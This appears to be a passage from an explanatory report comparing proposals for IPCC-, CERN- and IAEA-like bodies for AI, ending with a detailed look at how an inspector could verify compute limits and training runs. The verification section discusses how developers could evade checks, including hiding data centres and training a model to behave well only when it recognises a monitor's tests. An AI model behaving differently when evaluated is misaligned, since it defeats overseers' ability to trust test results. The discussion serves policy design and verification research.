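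The panel published its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the appointments. Its members had met in person once, for three days in Madrid, and held more than 60 meetings online. They split into seven working groups, on topics from the science of AI to child safety, and any member could read and join the other groups' work. The members affirmed their "broad" agreement with the text but did not have to endorse every point, and governments did not approve it.

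Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, told the General Assembly in June that a first report on such a short schedule could not be comprehensive. The first full annual report is due in 2027. Ressa said that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and she described the report as the floor of their concern, not the ceiling, according to an automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). So even a panel that drafts without governments can end up with cautious wording, because its own members must agree.

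The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers can decide on AI with too little evidence, or wait for better evidence and find that it comes too late. At the launch, Guterres drew a firmer conclusion from the same findings and told governments "do not wait," according to UN News (2026).

### How close the panels came to Hassabis's request

Both bodies do the job that Hassabis wanted done first. He had asked for something like the IPCC without saying who should sit on it, who should control its text or how often it should report, so almost any serious scientific panel would have qualified. He had been clearer that the work was urgent. The Bletchley countries acted quickly by diplomatic standards, but the UN panel's first report came out more than two and a half years after his interview.

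Hassabis also meant his proposed panel to be a first step towards joint safety research and perhaps audits. Neither of the panels governments created has a mandate to prepare for these. The UN panel's report calls for sustained dialogue between developers, governments and scientists, and suggests the UN as one possible host, but such dialogue would still fall some way short of a laboratory or an inspectorate.

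There is no good evidence that his call led to either body. The countries at Bletchley commissioned their report shortly after the interview, but Suleyman and Schmidt had called for an IPCC-like panel before he did. The United Nations traces its panel to the Global Digital Compact and to consultations with governments and others, and does not mention him. He may still have been among the people consulted.

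Other links between Google and the panels are easier to trace. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, co-chaired the advisory body that recommended the UN panel. Bengio co-wrote the July 2023 paper by Ho and colleagues, which proposed a scientific commission on frontier AI, and later led both bodies that governments created. Both men were closer to the decisions than someone giving a newspaper interview. But these links don't show that Google got what it wanted, and Bengio had his own views long before he led either body.

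Google DeepMind also has an employee on the UN panel. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research and healthcare innovation at the company, among the 40 members, along with people from Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce. All members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, so Barral does not represent Google and cannot make promises for it. Ressa acknowledged in her briefing that the members had felt the pull of "a heavily industry-funded field" and said they had resisted it. Barral brings the panel knowledge of how a large AI laboratory works, but her membership does not give it access to the company's files.

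The Preliminary Report cites publicly available material from Google, including the company's safety framework, a research paper on watermarking AI-generated images and a blog post by its chief executive. AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein structures, is one of the report's main examples of what AI can do for science. Google was not among the panel's donors, which were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

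### Whether a panel can add anything without company data

A scientific panel with no right to company data may do little more than repeat what is already public. Chatham House made a similar objection to a CERN-like body, adding that even when laboratories publish their safety findings, others learn of them late. This problem is worse for a panel that reports once a year, and the UN resolution makes it part of the panel's design by referring to existing research.

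The UN panel largely concedes the point for frontier models. Its report says developers design most of the methods for testing their own systems, while government experts mainly receive the test results that developers decide to share. Some disclosures are compulsory, but without independent assessment of the kind that medicines and aircraft undergo, assurance of safety otherwise "largely depends on developer goodwill". The panel cites the International AI Safety Report for this, so the experts on both bodies have identified the gap, but neither body can close it. The gap may also be growing, because developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed risk thresholds they set themselves, and outside researchers can publish little about models they cannot use.

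Suleyman and colleagues replied that a trustworthy panel could persuade companies to share information. That might work for information that is awkward but not damaging. It is less likely to work for a test result that could delay a product, the sort of information a panel would most want, and a company that refused would face no penalty.

A better reply is that governments may not know what is already public. The IPCC has never needed secret data to be useful, and few ministries have the staff to read thousands of papers on AI and judge which to believe. According to the United Nations report, even most advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up. The report also brings together findings that no laboratory controls. Employment fell roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed effects near zero, which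 suggests that institutions matter as well as technology. Researchers also found that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned "smallpox" into "syphilis", an error that a health minister could act on without seeing any company's files.

A panel can say a good deal from public evidence about jobs, languages, schools and hospitals, but much less about whether an unreleased model is dangerous or whether a developer's safeguards work. For example, one method the panel describes uses a model's internal activity to predict whether it is being honest. Outsiders can check that method on a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access than they usually have. Hassabis did not offer such access when he called for an IPCC-like panel in 2023.

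## The CERN-like project to build or study AGI

Hassabis has compared two different projects to CERN. In October 2023 he wanted a laboratory for safety research, but by 2026 he was describing something closer to a joint effort to build AGI itself. Governments would want a joint development project to train the world's most capable model, whereas a safety laboratory would leave that to a company such as Google.

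The safety laboratory would be easier to create. Chatham House suggests it could arrange access to several companies' models and compare them, which no company can do alone. It could also produce tests of a model's robustness, auditing tools, data for detecting bias and other things that companies have little commercial reason to pay for. It would miss some dangers, because certain harms appear only when people use a system for a particular purpose. It would also have no influence over how fast anyone built AGI, and by 2026 the pace was a large part of Hassabis's concern.

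### Hassabis's remarks at Davos and to Cleo Abram

In January 2026, during the World Economic Forum at Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. He replied "I think so," according to *Hassabis on the future of AI*. He then described an international equivalent of CERN in which the world's best minds would take "the final steps" together. Philosophers, social scientists and economists would join the technologists to work out what people want from AGI.

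Chang had asked about stopping, but Hassabis mostly discussed continuing the work jointly. In a pause, each company would keep its models, staff and computers and could resume work afterwards, whereas in a joint project the work would continue but the companies would hand over its last stage.

He also made the condition harder to meet. Chang had mentioned only companies, but Hassabis said that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". Robert Wright, who discussed the exchange in his newsletter, pointed out that this is easy to say when nobody expects the other players to agree. A conditional offer can still be useful if several laboratory heads make the same one and spell out its terms, because each can then see what the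 others would do. Hassabis gave no terms, so his answer did not commit Google to anything.

If governments would not cooperate, Hassabis's more modest alternative was cooperation between the heads of the leading laboratories, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a summary of the interview. He said he was on good terms with nearly all of them and mentioned close work with Anthropic on safety and security.

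Hassabis went further a couple of months later in an interview with Cleo Abram, who makes videos explaining technology. Versolexis has published an unofficial transcript. In his "ideal world", he said, the best scientists would have worked in "a kind of CERN-like effort" to understand each step on the way to AGI. This would have taken "maybe a decade or even two decades longer". He said people could have benefited in the meantime, because researchers could have built many specialised systems like AlphaFold and used them to look for medicines, materials and sources of energy.

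At Davos, Hassabis had put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%. Adding the decade or two he mentioned would move that date to between 2040 and 2050.

But he was describing something that had not happened. Language had turned out to be easier for AI than researchers expected, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and everyone was now locked into a "ferocious commercial pressure race", while the United States and China were also competing. He called himself a pragmatic engineer who had to deal with the world as he found it. He did not ask any government to create a CERN-like effort and did not offer to move Google's work into one.

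He also saw advantages in the way AI had developed. Progress was faster, and the public could use systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratories. Millions of users also found faults that a company's own testers missed. This last advantage is an argument against the project he would have preferred, because a small group of scientists working carefully in private might understand the theory of their system better than today's companies do and still be surprised by what happened when ordinary people used it. A joint project would need to release early versions, which would bring back part of the pressure it was supposed to remove.

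He told Abram that he still wanted international cooperation on safety among the leading laboratories, government safety institutes and academia. This is much closer to his 2023 request. By the spring of 2026, he thought the world had missed the ideal of joint development, but he still hoped for joint safety research. He did not name members, a source of money or a starting date for either.

### CERN's rules applied to AGI

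CERN works partly because its members agreed, in the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), to limit it to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". Discoveries such as the Higgs boson are not products, so a government can share its physicists' results without giving anything away to another country's industry. AGI would be worth a great deal of money to whoever had it first, so members of a joint project would have to settle who could sell the results, a question that CERN's founders could largely ignore.

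The Convention also requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. This reassures members that nobody is withholding discoveries and lets outside scientists check the work. A safety laboratory could follow the rule most of the time, though it might hold back a method for defeating a model's safeguards. A project that built AGI could not safely follow it, because once the weights of a powerful model are public, nobody can recall them, and anyone with enough computers can run the model or retrain it to ignore its safeguards. The project would have to keep its most important result secret, and countries outside it would have to trust that its intentions were good.

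Military work is an even harder problem. Under its Convention, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", which is a workable rule for a particle accelerator. But a general-purpose AI system that can find flaws in software is useful both for repairing them and for exploiting them in attacks. The project could refuse contracts from armed forces, but it could not easily stop a member state from using the finished system for defence, and some states would join in order to do so.

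CERN's Convention calls on member states to help scientific information move freely, but it also lets a state withhold anything it thinks would harm its security if shared. This exception has little effect on physics. In an AGI project it could exempt most of the important information, since a government could credibly claim that almost everything its best laboratory knew was a matter of national security.

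Each CERN member pays according to its national income, though the Council can cap what any one state pays towards a programme. Each member has one vote on the Council, which takes most decisions by simple majority. CERN has set Germany's share for 2026 at 20.4%, or about 252 million Swiss francs, and Estonia's at 0.17%, or about 2 million. Germany therefore pays more than 120 times as much as Estonia but has the same number of votes.

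Chatham House sees that principle as a protection. A broad membership with equal votes makes it harder for one state, or a company with influence over one state, to take control, and the Council was able to suspend Russia's observer status in March 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Smaller countries would want the same protection in an AGI project, but the United States and China would probably see it differently. As the world's two largest economies, they would owe by far the largest contributions under CERN's formula. They would have no obvious reason to accept an arrangement in which a majority of small states could then outvote them on how to use the most valuable technology they possessed.

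An AGI project could copy the sentence in CERN's Convention that forbids directors and staff to take instructions from governments or other outside authorities, but recruiting the staff would be harder. Physicists who want to use the world's largest collider have to go to CERN, whereas AI researchers can work for companies. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues note in *CERN for AI* that laboratories such as Google DeepMind have offered leading researchers millions of dollars in equity. A public project would need to pay far more than governments usually do, or attract people who cared more about its purpose than about the money.

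CERN is also slow by the standards of AI. Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026) reports that the Council asked management in May 2026 to prepare a decision on a new, larger accelerator. The Council hopes to be ready to decide by 2028, and construction could come only after that. Data centres are quicker to build, since engineers can add chips and servers in stages, as Chatham House points out. Still, 25 governments that need years to decide whether to build one machine would struggle to supervise an AGI project. If Hassabis's estimate is right, the project might reach its goal at about the time they agreed on its budget.

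None of these problems rules out a safety laboratory. It could publish most of its findings, stay out of military work and give every member a vote without requiring any state to give up control of a powerful system. CERN's rules suit what Hassabis asked for in 2023 much better than what he described in 2026.

### CERN's budget beside Alphabet's

Particle physics and AI differ most in who can afford the equipment. CERN's 25 member states are due to contribute 1.23 billion Swiss francs in 2026, and its associate members about 44 million. The total is roughly 1.28 billion francs, or about $1.6 billion at $1.25 to the franc.

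Alphabet expects to make $195 billion to $205 billion in capital investments in the same year, according to S&P Global (2026). The midpoint, $200 billion, is 125 times CERN's annual contributions. W.Media's *AI infrastructure demand pushes Alphabet’s 2026 capex guidance to US$ 205 billion* (2026) reports that Alphabet spent $44.9 billion in the second quarter alone, equivalent to CERN's annual contributions about every three days.

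The two sums cover different things. About 60% of Alphabet's money is for servers and the rest for data centres and networking equipment, and much of this will run Google's search engine, YouTube and the cloud services it sells to other businesses. Members' contributions to CERN pay for running costs as well as equipment, while Alphabet's figure leaves out its researchers' salaries. Even if only a tenth of Alphabet's investment went towards developing frontier models, that would be $20 billion, more than twelve times what CERN receives from its members.

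European states pooled their money at CERN because none of them could build large particle accelerators alone. Google can build its own computing infrastructure for AI, and Alphabet expects to invest even more in 2027. A government therefore cannot persuade Google to join an AGI project by offering to share the cost. It would have to offer something else, such as an assurance that rivals would also slow down, or compel Google by law.

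Rich governments could raise $200 billion if they wanted to, but most of them have no company like Alphabet and could not match its spending alone, so the original argument for CERN still applies to them. This is one reason European officials have been the most receptive to the idea.

### Europe's plans for a "CERN for AI"

In her programme for 2024 to 2029, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised to propose a European AI Research Council that would "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". Her stated aims were to make Europe more competitive and "a global leader in AI innovation", whereas Hassabis wanted the world's scientists to slow down and take the last steps towards AGI together.

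In 2024, Juijn and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, took up her idea and estimated its cost at €30–35 billion over three years. The following January, the centre published a blueprint, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), which answers far more of the practical questions than Hassabis has. *Building CERN for AI* proposes an institution to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI and put it to use. The institution would study how models work internally and how to make them reliable, scale up the most promising methods into advanced systems, build applications for medicine, climate and other fields, and improve the hardware.

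The founding members would be the EU and other European Economic Area countries, along with trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. The United States and China are not listed as founders. Other countries could become partial members, with access to less sensitive work but no vote. Businesses from non-member countries could join particular programmes under strict security rules.

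A board of member countries would have ultimate control. Two boards of independent experts would advise it, one on whether the institution was keeping to its mission and the other on whether to scale up or release particular models. The executive director could appoint and dismiss the other directors but could not add layers of management without the board's permission. Petropoulos and colleagues also wanted the institution to specify beforehand which advances in AI would trigger tighter oversight, so that nobody would have to invent new checks during a crisis. Hassabis's remarks about the "final steps" include nothing like this, and it would be a good addition.

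About €25 billion of the money would go on data centres. The EU, member governments and selected companies would provide most of the initial funding, and the institution could later earn income by licensing its models and renting out spare computing power. Petropoulos and colleagues recommended setting it up as a Joint Undertaking, a kind of partnership that the EU can create under Article 187 of its treaty and already uses for its supercomputers. The whole three-year budget of €35 billion ($42 billion at $1.20 to the euro) is less than Alphabet invested in the second quarter of 2026.

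Despite its name, the design draws as much on ARPA as on CERN. ARPA, now called DARPA, is the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. Programme directors would have great freedom to back several risky ideas at once, expecting most to fail. The institution would keep some of its models closed and sell licences to them, whereas CERN would publish them. It would also work on security, and Juijn and colleagues expected it to help Europe respond to threats such as cyberwarfare. These changes are sensible for a project with commercial and military value, but they show that such a project could keep few of CERN's rules.

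It is less clear how far the think tank shared von der Leyen's economic aim. Petropoulos and colleagues set two basic requirements for the institution. It should one day be able to advance the world's most capable AI responsibly, and it should improve Europe's competitiveness and security "from day one". They open their case with Europe's lack of large technology companies and its slow adoption of AI. Yet Juijn and colleagues wrote that "perhaps most significantly" nobody had solved the scientific problem of making frontier AI safe, and the blueprint reserves at least a quarter of the institution's spending on staff and computing for basic research into reliability and similar questions. Safety is a real part of the plan, but the plan would also add another competitor in frontier AI, and its members would join partly to gain on their rivals.

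Google DeepMind had a very small part in this plan. Petropoulos and colleagues thank fourteen people for input or written feedback, including Sébastian Krier, a policy researcher at the company, and Miles Brundage, one of Ho's co-authors in July 2023. Krier was not an author, and the acknowledgements do not show which parts he commented on or whether he liked the result, so his name is poor evidence that Hassabis influenced the plan. The think tank presents its work as a response to von der Leyen and to Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness.

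By January 2025, the EU had built something much more modest. Its AI Factories programme gave start-ups and academics access to supercomputers. Petropoulos and colleagues calculated that €400 million, the limit on computing investment for a single factory, would buy and connect about 5,000 advanced chips, while private developers were building clusters of more than 100,000. A few months earlier, Juijn and colleagues had counted about 32,000 AI chips, many from older generations, across the EU's eight shared supercomputers. Microsoft alone was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024.

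The EU's research programmes were also open to some outsiders. Canada had agreed to pay €99.3 million to take part in Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund, and Britain had joined the supercomputing partnership. These arrangements resemble CERN in that several countries pay for equipment that visiting researchers can use. But they had no common plan for AGI, and they did not ask companies to slow down or to bring in their own models.

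### The case for one project, and the case against

The best argument for a single AGI project is that it could end the race Hassabis complained about. A company that delays a model for six more months of testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. If the rivals worked in one project, a delay would not put any of them behind the others. They could finish studying one system before building the next, which is what Hassabis meant by understanding each step.

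A joint project would also avoid two problems that Ho and colleagues saw in a safety laboratory: getting access to models, and keeping safety researchers close to the people who build them. Builders and testers would work for the same employer, so they could tell each other about a dangerous fault on the day they found it, without asking a company's lawyers first.

Another argument for the project is fairness. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, has argued that an international institution could do this research in a controlled setting and without a profit motive. Governments could then share the benefits by agreement, and countries without an AI industry would have some say in a technology that will affect them. Hassabis made a similar point at Davos, saying that the final steps should involve "all of society".

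The most serious objection is that a single project would concentrate power. Competing companies at least limit one another. If one hides a fault, another may find it, and a researcher who thinks her employer reckless can leave and work elsewhere. A single project would remove those checks and put the most capable AI system under one management. It would need very strong internal controls to compensate, and it would need them before the system existed, when nobody could be sure what they had to control. Petropoulos and colleagues seriously attempted such controls with their boards and triggers, but their institution would still have had rivals.

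Large companies could also end up running the project. They have most of the expertise and equipment, so governments would depend on them for staff, advice and perhaps data centres. Chatham House lists this among its concerns about even a safety laboratory. Companies would have much more reason to seek control of a project that built AGI, and one that supplied half the engineers might have more influence than the members' votes would suggest.

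A third worry is that someone could steal the project's model weights, and with them the result of all that joint effort. An international project might also be harder to guard than a company, because it would employ people from many countries and member governments would expect access. Juijn and colleagues imagined one main centre for staff and between one and five separate computing centres, so a single project could have up to six sites to protect. The blueprint would restrict access by level of membership and allow members to expel a state that passed on technology without permission, though expulsion would not recover stolen weights.

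However, a single project could be more secure than the least careful company is now, if governments put real effort into guarding it. Several companies currently hold frontier models, each with its own standard of security, and a thief can choose the weakest. The project's security would depend on whether members cared more about security or equal access, and they would disagree about that.

All the benefits depend on who joins. If the United States joined and China did not, American researchers would still fear that a Chinese laboratory was about to overtake them, and the project would be under pressure to hurry. The same would be true if every government joined but one wealthy company stayed out. The project might then add to that pressure by creating a larger and better-funded competitor. Chatham House notes that starting an international body is arguably harder now than just after the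 Second World War, partly because of rivalry between the United States and China.

A project with a long lead could tolerate a few outsiders because it would not have to rush. But it would first have to build that lead by moving faster than companies that already invest tens of billions of dollars every quarter. Governments could shorten the process by buying or taking over one of the leading companies, though Hassabis has not suggested this.

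### MAGIC and the ban on rivals

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, an October 2023 paper by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposed a consortium that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on all other advanced AI development, although anyone could still build narrow systems for particular tasks. The members would share the benefits.

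MAGIC is an extreme case that shows what a joint project would need to end the race completely. As long as the ban held, the consortium could take ten or twenty years over the work, as Hassabis told Abram he would have liked. The plan also fits his idea of benefiting from specialised systems such as AlphaFold in the meantime. He has not endorsed MAGIC, and he described scientists choosing to collaborate, not governments forbidding them to do anything else. But he said at Davos that a pause would be useless unless the whole world agreed. If he meant that strictly, a voluntary project would need either every serious developer to join or some way of stopping those who refused.

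The ban would also worsen the problem of power, because no lawful competitor could test the consortium's claims about its own system, and researchers who thought the consortium was going wrong could not start another laboratory. Governments would have to decide who could dismiss its leaders, who could stop a training run and what would happen if a majority of members wanted to use AGI against a minority. CERN's system of one vote per state was not designed for such decisions.

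The ban would also be hard to apply. States would have to keep revising its scope, a problem Ho and colleagues had warned of for any rule aimed at frontier AI. They would also have to decide what to do about the models, chips and staff that companies already had. Google would lose the right to pursue AGI on its own, although it could continue its work on specialised systems. Countries that did not sign could still build AGI unless members were willing to cut off their chip supply or threaten harsher measures. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the question of whether governments would agree to such an arrangement.

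Even governments that agreed would fear that others were cheating, and a ban would give them more reason to fear it, because a secret project is more tempting when everyone else has stopped and whoever succeeds will have no competition. The members of MAGIC would therefore need inspectors who could tell ordinary uses of computing power from forbidden ones. CERN offers no model for such inspections, because nobody has ever needed to ban private colliders.

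## The IAEA-like monitor and what it would have to check

If countries did not trust one another to keep a rule on AI, the rule would need inspectors who, like the IAEA's, had a right of access and something to count. Governments could grant access by treaty, but researchers are still working out what the inspectors would count.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The legal duty comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons that join it promise not to acquire any. Each then signs an agreement that lets the IAEA check all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, declared or not. The United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom, which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, have no such duty. They have volunteered lists of facilities, and the IAEA chooses some to inspect. According to Nuclear Engineering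 International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only under agreements that cover specific items.

A state that has signed a full agreement declares its nuclear material and facilities to the Agency. It describes the layout of each facility and how material moves through it, and keeps accounts of the material it holds, receives and ships. It must provide the design of a new plant before any nuclear material arrives, so that the Agency can decide where to take measurements.

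Inspectors then check the accounts by comparing the operator's records with the state's reports, counting and measuring items, putting seals on containers, reviewing camera footage and taking environmental samples. The IAEA Statute gives them access "at all times to all places and data", but only as needed to account for the material and check whether the state is keeping its promises.

An accurate declaration can still be incomplete. Until the 1990s, inspectors concentrated on the sites that states had declared. After some states were found to have hidden nuclear work elsewhere, the Agency's Board in 1997 approved a model for an additional agreement with wider powers. Since then, inspectors have also looked for signs of undeclared activity throughout a country. An AI monitor would likewise have to check declarations and find undeclared activity, which is the harder job.

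If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. This is rare, and the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) counted six cases of non-compliance up to June 2022. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. According to Gauquelin and Zappei (2026), in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, the step was largely symbolic because Russia and China voted against it and can veto any sanctions.

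### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The IAEA plans its inspections around what it calls a significant quantity, roughly the amount of material at which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, and for natural uranium it is 10 tonnes of the metal.

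Outsiders can use these figures to judge how serious a discrepancy is. Before the airstrikes of June 2025, the Agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and its fate has been uncertain since the strikes. The natural uranium that inspectors found missing in Libya in 2023 was about a quarter of a significant quantity.

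The Agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components. Its estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore have to check the materials that can be converted faster more often.

Physics does not completely determine the numbers. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the Agency adopted the lower number, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its members would have to pay for the extra inspections. But the figures differ only by a factor of two, and both agencies can weigh plutonium.

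### OpenAI's call and Hassabis's

OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* on 22 May 2023, five months before Hassabis spoke to the Guardian. In it, co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than AGI.

Under their proposal, this authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a system and how they secured it. The power to restrict deployment would make it stronger than the IAEA, which mostly checks and reports. The authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. Altman and his colleagues wanted smaller projects left free of licences and audits, and they thought tracking computing power and energy use might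 make the idea workable.

They also suggested that companies begin by voluntarily adopting parts of what the agency might one day require, and that individual countries then put the requirements into effect. But OpenAI did not promise to go first, and it did not give a figure for the threshold, a list of members or a budget.

Hassabis was briefer and more hesitant. His October 2023 remark about auditing AI systems "one day" left open which systems he meant and what would happen if one failed. His 2026 comparison of his proposed standards body with the IAEA did tie the idea to a particular organisation. OpenAI's 2023 call was more useful to an official because it named powers and a rough way to decide whom they would apply to, though the official would still have had to find an AI equivalent of the IAEA's 8 kg figure.

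### What an AI inspector could count

Researchers have worked on this problem in some detail since then. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND that has not been through formal peer review, started from a framework the IAEA uses and adapted it. An AI monitor would have to establish four things:

- that developers produced their models in the way they declared;
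- that those models comply with the rules;
- that the data centres it knows about did no other large-scale work;
- that nobody has a large hidden data centre.

A developer who wanted to cheat would target the check that was easiest to evade, so the system would be roughly as strong as that check.

Baker and colleagues would track computing power rather than electricity, code or data, because electricity has too many other uses, and code and data take up too little space to find. The specialised chips that provide it are therefore AI's closest equivalent to uranium. They are physical objects, frontier developers need thousands of them, and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that only three firms make the high-speed memory the chips need.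 A monitor could follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre.

Chips that have already left the factory are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the rest, but that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for. Eight kilograms of plutonium is a concern wherever it is, but even a complete register of chips would not show whether they were being used to design a drug or to train a dangerous model.

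A monitor could look for data centres instead. They are large, use a lot of electricity and need powerful cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's survey of big sites located 15% of the world's frontier chips from public sources alone. But small sites look ordinary from outside, as *How to Catch a GPU* shows for facilities with computing power equivalent to various numbers of H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip.

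| H100s or equivalent | Power needed | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Tall cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Electricity records could help, but a constant load of 10 megawatts could also come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. These results are for data centres that nobody is trying to hide. If a government were trying to hide sites, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out ones with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

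Whether such a site matters depends on how large a training run the agreement allows, and the gap between the proposals on this is much wider than the gap between the IAEA and the US Department of Energy. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight schemes for checking AI agreements. Only four would prohibit training above a set limit. The limit is 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two, so the strictest is a thousandth of the loosest.

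An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If developers achieve 40% of that, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would reach the strictest limit, 10²⁴ operations, in three days, the middle one in a month, and the loosest, 10²⁷, in about eight years. Satellites might therefore be adequate for enforcing the loosest limit but useless for enforcing the strictest.

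A monitor with access to a data centre could also check how much computing a training run used, along with its code and data. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), it could confirm that declared chips were running existing models rather than training large new ones. It could also automatically review training code for unfamiliar methods, which would help catch a developer who did forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then used the results on a large monitored one. But a limit on the operations used in training would have to keep falling as training became more efficient, and each reduction would bring smaller and less visible sites under the rules.

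The last candidate is what a model can do. This is closest to what governments care about, since a large number of operations is not objectionable in itself. A monitor could test whether a model helped people make biological weapons or break into computer networks. But it could test only the models it knew about, and checking public products would not reveal a system that a developer kept for its own use. A dishonest developer might also recognise the monitor's questions and make the model behave well only when answering them. Baker and colleagues add that existing tests are limited measures of risk, so passing them is weaker evidence than finding the correct weight of plutonium.

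Inspectors also can't use a test to work out where to look. A monitor would therefore need to count chips to find the important sites, then test the models there, because chips and data centres don't show whether a model is dangerous.

### A declared training run in a known data centre

Suppose governments agreed that nobody may deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a monitor has tested it. A company declares a 100-day training run on 20,000 H100s in a data centre the monitor already knows about. At 40% of the chips' maximum speed, the run uses about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, so the rule applies.

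The company first gives the monitor a confidential declaration. Under the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, the declaration would cover the training code and data, the finished model, intermediate results and how heavily the company used its chips. Inspectors visit to confirm that the 20,000 chips are there, though they could do some of this by video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists remote inspection as a relatively established method that is intrusive mainly during setup.

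The monitor next checks that the company trained the model as it claimed. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors can pick one of these copies, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared code and data, and see whether the result matches the next saved copy. They need to repeat only a few stretches, as long as the company can't predict which. Researchers still have to find reliable ways to spot code and data designed to fool this check.

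The company might also have used the chips for something else in those 100 days. To check, the monitor can estimate the total computing from power meters and other sensors and compare it with the declaration. If the estimate were 8 × 10²⁵ operations, that would be 10²⁵ more than declared, enough for a second model at the size where the rule begins. If the estimate could be off by 10%, the company could hide about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. That would be acceptable under this rule, but it is seven times the strictest limit anyone has proposed.

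Another method is to record the data that enters and leaves the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to do this even if the inspectors and the company do not trust each other's processors. The record would give inspectors raw evidence of how the company had used a cluster, but they would still have to analyse it to decide whether the company had complied.

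Finally, the monitor tests the finished model. If the model passes, the company may deploy it. If the records are inconsistent, the monitor can ask for an explanation, investigate further or demand that the cluster pause. The monitor would then depend on governments to impose penalties, as the IAEA does.

Parts of this are possible now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as ready to use, though it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Baker and colleagues expect that most of the technical checks will need much more research before they can resist cheating. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. Governments that wanted an agreement badly enough could station people in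 data centres. Whistleblower schemes and staff interviews would also need little new technology.

Even if every check at one data centre succeeded, the monitor would learn nothing about a second one that the company or its government had hidden.

### Objections to an IAEA for AI

The most basic objection is that AI has no equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). IAEA inspectors can demand access because states have promised to give it, and no government has made a similar promise about AI. Copying the NPT would not be enough either. If the leading AI powers could choose which sites to open to inspection, as the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT do, the treaty would largely exempt the United States and China.

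Inspection rules can come before a general treaty. The IAEA's Board approved its first safeguards system in January 1961, for reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, and extended it to larger ones in 1964. The NPT opened for signature only in 1968. Governments could start AI inspections in a similarly limited way, for instance by checking that exported chips are where the buyer said they would be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* presents such checks as a trial of methods that a wider agreement might need later.

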